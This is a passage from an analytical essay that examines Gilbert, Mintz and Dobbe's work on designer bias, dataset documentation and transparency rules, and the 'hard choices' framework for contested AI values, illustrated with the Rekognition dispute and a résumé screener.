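Gilbert and Mintz partly answer this when discussing the captioning and word-vector studies, where they recommend more gender diversity in research teams. A colleague who has taken a long break might well react where the others don't. But a mixed team can still share a prejudice, and the nine rules omit the recommendation, requiring engineers to know only about their teammates' professional backgrounds.

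Double-blind checks do better because they compare judgments without waiting for anyone to feel uneasy. But the check in the example worked only because somebody removed the dates. Recruiters who could see the gaps would probably have marked down the same people as the model, which had learned from recruiters like them. A team that has never wondered about gaps has no reason to remove the dates.

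Documentation is the best of these answers because it doesn't require the team to notice anything. If the documentation shows that the model predicts invitations to interview, an outsider can object to that even when the whole team is happy with the ranking. But then the designers' aliefs play no part in finding the problem, and the method is ordinary auditing. It also works only if the outsider can get the documentation.

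### Changing the reaction itself

Documentation has another limit if the aim is to change how designers react. Gendler holds that people cannot choose their aliefs at will but can change them indirectly, through habit. Someone who keeps doing the thing that makes them hesitate may eventually stop hesitating, because repetition builds new associations. Gendler writes in *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008) that an alief can be inborn or can come from habit. She ends *Alief and Belief* with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts, as builders become builders by building. A person can cultivate an alief in full knowledge of what she is doing, whereas if she tricks herself into a belief, she has to hide from herself how she did it.

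The six rules for data and models require records, access and models that people can understand, but they do not include practice that would change a person's automatic reactions. An engineer might read the datasheet, accept that gaps in a work history do not predict poor work, and still feel some doubt whenever she sees one. On Gendler's account she would need a routine, perhaps reading hundreds of applications with gaps alongside the good reviews the applicants later earned. Removing the dates is more like closing one's eyes on the glass bridge, because it hides the gaps without changing how she reacts to them.

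The training about psychological bias that Gilbert and Mintz want for engineers has the same problem. They cite no evidence that it changes what engineers do. A course can teach an engineer that people judge career gaps harshly, but if Gendler is right, that belief may leave her own reaction to them much as it was. It might still help her notice the reaction. A fair test would be to plant known faults in a model and compare how many of them trained and untrained engineers find.

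Gendler allows that a person whose aliefs and beliefs diverge can still function well if they are good at suppressing the contrary impulse. An engineer who knows she is wary of gaps could build a fair screener without losing that wariness, if she follows a checklist that stops her from acting on it. The nine rules are better suited to this modest goal than to the deeper change that the word "therapy" suggests.

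### Do developers keep and publish the records?

The data rules work only if someone writes the records and lets others read them. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first released in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin compared the documentation of 100 popular datasets with a checklist based largely on datasheets. Very few datasets met more than half of it. Of the 100 pages, 95 described what people had already used the data for, and 57 gave the creators' purpose in making it. Only one mentioned an ethical review, and none analysed the potential impact on the people in the data. Of the 38 datasets about people, two came with information about consent. Rondina and colleagues looked only at the page where users download the data, so some creators may have written more elsewhere. But a user who relies on that page will learn much more about how to use a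 dataset than about the context it came from, which Gilbert and Mintz most wanted recorded.

Companies that build general-purpose models also disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Five of these covered the properties of the training data, such as its size, its mix of languages and whether any outsider had access to it. The average score on those five was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. On the twelve indicators about how companies had acquired their data, the average was 31%. IBM scored 100% on both sets, so full disclosure is possible. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage it. This is a difficulty for the "contestable" rule, because a company that publishes its data also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The models they assessed, including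 Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, are no longer the newest.

Some governments now require part of this. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, and nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They gave the summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, an A for transparency and the Microsoft document a D. In response to the template's question about whether public data went into the model, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

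At the time, the EU could not yet punish anyone for a missing summary. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which may have changed what companies publish. xAI is challenging a similar law in California. On 18 November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to block enforcement against the company, and the court had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

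Even full compliance would not give Gilbert and Mintz what they asked for, because a summary can list where the data came from without explaining why anyone chose it or thought it representative. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such laws will not bring accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including tools for screening job applicants, but the EU has postponed the rules for some of these systems until December 2027 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

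A team that builds a résumé screener today may well start from another company's general-purpose model. Although the team can document its own 10,000 applications, it cannot write a datasheet for text that the other company collected and will not describe. Under Gilbert and Mintz's scheme, responsibility for that gap passes to the team's model selection and training and then, because such models are hard to interpret, to its engineers, who would have to answer for a dataset they have never seen.

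## From epistemic therapy to hard choices

In November 2019, ten months after the Honolulu conference, Gilbert and Mintz posted another paper about moral disagreement over AI systems, this time with Roel Dobbe, the lead author of the 2018 position paper. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) ask how anyone can decide that a system is safe when the people it affects mean different things by "safe". AIES accepted the paper for its 2020 conference, and a heavily revised version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Both versions, which never mention alief, are about conflict among stakeholders, a group that includes everyone a system affects, even indirectly.

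### Rekognition and the members of Congress

The 2019 preprint centres on a dispute between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) over Rekognition, a cloud service Amazon sells that lets customers search their own image collections for faces. The ACLU collected publicly available arrest photographs and had Rekognition compare them with photographs of sitting members of Congress. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, and a disproportionate share, 40%, were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the tool was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the tool reports a match, lower than Amazon recommended for such a risky task. The ACLU also hadn't explained in detail how it assembled its photographs, so the choice of photographs may have caused some of the skew.

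Suppose a police force searches for 1,000 faces, 10 of which belong to people in its database. At a low threshold, the tool finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly matches 50 other people. At a high threshold, it finds 6 and wrongly matches 1. Raising the threshold therefore spares 49 people a false match but misses 3 more people who are in the database. More testing would make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't determine how many missed suspects are acceptable to prevent one wrongful match.

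Dobbe and colleagues argue that Amazon and the ACLU both cared about protecting people but had different people in mind. Amazon had agreed on the tool's parameters with the customers who meant to use it, and the tool worked by that standard. The ACLU was concerned with people who had no such agreement and for whom a later correction would come too late. On this account, the dispute can end only if one kind of protection takes absolute priority or if an outside standard determines where each applies.

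Better accuracy might not have satisfied everyone either. Waymo regularly published safety reports on its driverless cars, but residents of Phoenix still complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of a beta test. Some people reject the technology altogether. The preprint cites Luke Stark, who argues that the ability to rank faces at scale will push any government towards discrimination, and that regulators should therefore ban facial recognition almost everywhere. It contrasts him with Kosinski, who defended the study of sexual orientation as a way to understand people better.

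This explains well why Amazon's reply did not end the argument, since a recommended threshold protects nobody if a police officer is free to ignore it. But part of the dispute was a factual question that someone could have tested by running the same photographs at the recommended threshold and counting the false matches by race. Dobbe and colleagues don't ask for that test, though its result would have mattered to both sides.

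### Options on a par

Dobbe and colleagues turn to the philosopher Ruth Chang for the part that no test would settle. Chang argues that, contrary to what people tend to assume, two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this parity, and it arises when the options matter about as much as each other but in very different ways. One sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If two careers were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in one would make it better, but often it doesn't.

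The 2019 preprint illustrates the idea with someone choosing between a banana and a doughnut for breakfast. Nutrition and taste have no common unit, but a person who wants to lose weight can compare them in light of that goal. This shows that people can compare things without a common unit, but it is a poor example of a hard choice because the banana clearly suits the goal better. Any hard choice came earlier, when the person decided whether losing weight was worth giving up doughnuts.

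Chang thinks that when the reasons on each side are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to one option and standing for it. This is plausible for one person's choice of career, but it is harder to see how it works for a public dispute. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) acknowledge that Chang had a single decision-maker in mind, but reply that hard choices become political once they involve many people with different interests and unequal power.

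I think they underrate two problems here.

A commitment gives a reason to the person who makes it. If Amazon commits itself to catching more suspects, an innocent woman whom the tool matches with an arrest photograph has no new reason to accept the result. People who disagree also may not be facing parity. A civil liberties lawyer may find it obvious that sparing the innocent matters more, while a police chief finds it just as obvious that catching suspects does, and neither thinks the options are on a par. They need a fair way to decide, which parity does not supply.

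Dobbe and colleagues draw here on the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that democracies learn from dissent because people who object to a law give lawmakers evidence that it needs amending or repealing. Anderson writes that such dissent is needed "not simply to keep the majority in check" but also to make decisions deliberative and experimental. Dobbe and colleagues therefore call in their 2019 preprint for channels through which people can object before, during and after the developers' commitment to a set of values.

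The 2021 article defines dissent as deliberate feedback that differs from earlier inputs and challenges the grounds on which people had agreed to a system's specification. If a man reports that Rekognition has confused him with somebody else, engineers can count the error and adjust the threshold. If he says instead that the police should not be searching crowds for faces, changing the threshold will not address his objection, which is dissent under this definition.

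### Three responses to vagueness

The 2021 article also uses philosophical theories of vagueness to sort existing proposals for safe AI. The standard puzzle about vagueness is when a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time stops being a heap.

Epistemicists answer that there is an exact number, though nobody knows it. Applied to values, their view implies that one option is always better than, worse than or equal to another, and that more information would help show which. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with William MacAskill's work on how to act under moral uncertainty, and with Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should start out unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. On this view, preference learning is the preferred form of feedback. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour can be hard to observe, and that observing it closely enough may amount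 to surveillance.

Ontic incomparabilists think that even complete knowledge of the universe would not reveal a cutoff. On the corresponding view of values, no scheme could capture or rank everything people care about. Its supporters tend to favour refusal, the outright rejection of a system, as when Stark compared facial recognition to plutonium. Dobbe and colleagues consider it an open question whether refusal can lead to a fairer society without other kinds of feedback.

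For semantic indeterminists, a word's boundaries depend on the community that uses it, so Persians and Romans could draw the line for "heap" in different places without disagreeing about the sand. Dobbe and colleagues place much of the research on algorithmic fairness under this view, along with the tools companies use to check for bias. The feedback in this case is equitable outcomes across groups. But machine-learning researchers and most other people mean different things by "fairness", and even with a metric, somebody has to decide which meaning to use.

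The sorting of examples under theories of vagueness is loose. Mark Zuckerberg once said he would bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. The 2019 preprint treats this remark as an example of semantic indeterminacy, while the 2021 article moves it to epistemicism, where it fits much better. Heaps are also a doubtful model for moral conflict. A builder and a customer lose nothing by agreeing to call 1,000 grains a heap, but nobody would set the threshold for a police search so casually.

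The practical point holds without the theory, because each kind of feedback misses something. Preference learning applied to Rekognition would mostly learn what paying customers want, since the people whose faces they search never change the settings. A ban would protect those people but also end harmless uses. Equal error rates would not show whether a city's residents want the system.

### Four practices and their dilemmas

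The 2021 article replaces a single kind of feedback with four proposed practices, each with a dilemma and a form of judgement that developers should cultivate.

| Practice | Dilemma | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification: deciding whom the system serves and who has a say | Inclusion or resolution: hear enough people, yet finish with requirements that a team can meet | Solidarity |
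| Featurization: deciding what the model can represent | Underfeaturized or misfeaturized: leave out something that matters, or encode it in a way that shuts out objections | Context discernment |
| Optimization: deciding how to tune and test the system | Verification or validation: check the system against its specification, or in real use | Stewardship |
| Integration: deciding what people can do once the system is running | Exit or voice: let people leave, or let them press for changes | Public accountability |

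The practices form a cycle, so developers and stakeholders may have to return to the specification if they find a problem in testing. Dobbe and colleagues say that they must settle early any disagreement that would stop the system from working, and leave the rest for stakeholders to interpret as they use it. If people still object to the model's design and can't reach consensus, not building the system should remain an option.

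The third dilemma's definitions of "verification" and "validation" need correcting. Engineers normally use "verification" for checking that they built the system right, according to its specification, and "validation" for checking that they built the right system, one that meets its users' needs. The 2019 preprint reverses these definitions. In the 2021 article, each definition opens with a question in the standard sense, but the reversed phrases remain in brackets, and users' needs still come under verification. Yet the preprint follows normal usage in its discussion of Rekognition, where Amazon had verified the tool internally and the ACLU's test pointed to weak validation.

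These four dilemmas are also not hard choices in Chang's sense, though hard choices may arise in them. Underfeaturizing and misfeaturizing are both mistakes, so nobody has to choose between them as goods. Verification and validation compete for a team's time, but a safe system needs both. Dobbe and colleagues themselves want people to have both exit and voice.

They are useful places to look, even for the résumé-screening team whose members all distrusted career gaps. Under the 2021 framework, that team would have to consult people with gaps while it was deciding what to build. One of them might argue that the model shouldn't see gaps at all, even if they predict which applicants get interviews. After release, a rejected applicant would have a way to challenge the ranking, which matters more if other employers use similar tools and exit is unrealistic.

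But Dobbe and colleagues do not say what happens if the company hears the applicants' objections and changes nothing. They call their framework conceptual and decline to recommend particular laws. In a June 2021 draft of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz wrote that success would require forms of oversight and dissent that "have the teeth" to respond to hazards. In the published version, they refer to "citizen deliberation" at that point and omit the phrase about teeth. Unless someone has the power to delay or stop a release, the company can treat the applicants' objections as mere advice.

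### What carries over from the therapy

Gilbert and Mintz traced a clash through data, model and engineers, and the later papers likewise look for problems at each stage of development. Both projects express distrust of purely formal fixes and aim to change developers as well as their methods, though the later papers replace emotional intelligence and training about bias with solidarity and stewardship, among other things.

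The largest change is that the hard choices papers treat perceived bias as a political problem. In the AIES paper, Gilbert and Mintz wrote that it belongs to the philosophy of mind more than to "ethics proper". In the later papers, other people can say that something is wrong even if the designer hasn't recoiled from it. In Amazon's case, the ACLU noticed the problem, and Amazon's reply gives no hint that its engineers felt a clash.

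The two projects would also treat the ACLU's test differently. Gilbert and Mintz wanted engineers to manage bias "well beneath the psychological threshold of moral outrage", and regretted that outrage had defined how the public received well-known cases. By that standard, the headlines about Congress show that engineers failed to detect bias early. Dobbe and colleagues would treat such an objection as feedback that developers should have invited.

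The 2021 article also assigns responsibility more widely than the therapy, whose chain of blame ended with the engineers. It calls it "too narrow" to leave political reflection to developers. They work within their own hierarchies, and a few technology companies control much of the software and computing power they depend on. For example, a team may build its screener on another company's model.

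The later papers lose something useful by dropping alief. They call for context discernment in developers but barely explain why a well-meaning person might lack it. They also don't account for the public's gut reactions, which can be as prejudiced as any designer's. Suppose parents object to a school-admissions tool because it treats same-sex couples like everyone else. Their complaint is deliberate and challenges the specification, so it counts as dissent. It would be good to ask them, as the therapy does, whether the claim or the reaction ought to change.

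The idea that the therapy paper foreshadowed all this is an interpretation of its content. The 2019 preprint cites neither the therapy paper nor the 2018 position paper. Both 2021 versions cite only the position paper, and none of the three authors seems to have explained the connection in print. However, when the preprint describes Wang and Kosinski's study, it repeats the therapy paper's phrase "the predictive power of AI models can be harnessed to" and continues almost identically. The therapy paper also contains hints of the later position, such as the rule that people should be able to contest data about themselves, and a closing request that engineers see vulnerable groups as part of the context they work in.

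### Reception and later work

Work that cites or uses the therapy paper is hard to find, though some may exist. The hard choices framework has received modest academic attention. Delft University of Technology's undated entry for *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* lists 15 citations in the Scopus database.

Gilbert continued to work on the political side of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*, a short profile from his time as a doctoral student, mentions his interest in popular sovereignty as a way to resolve ambiguities in norms, and in automated vehicles that respond to public concerns. In 2022 he and several colleagues proposed "reward reports" for systems that keep learning after release. In these reports, designers record what a system is optimising for and why they chose that goal, and they update the reports as the system and its effects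 change. This extends the therapy's requirement to write down assumptions to the period after release, when a datasheet about the original training data would be of little help.
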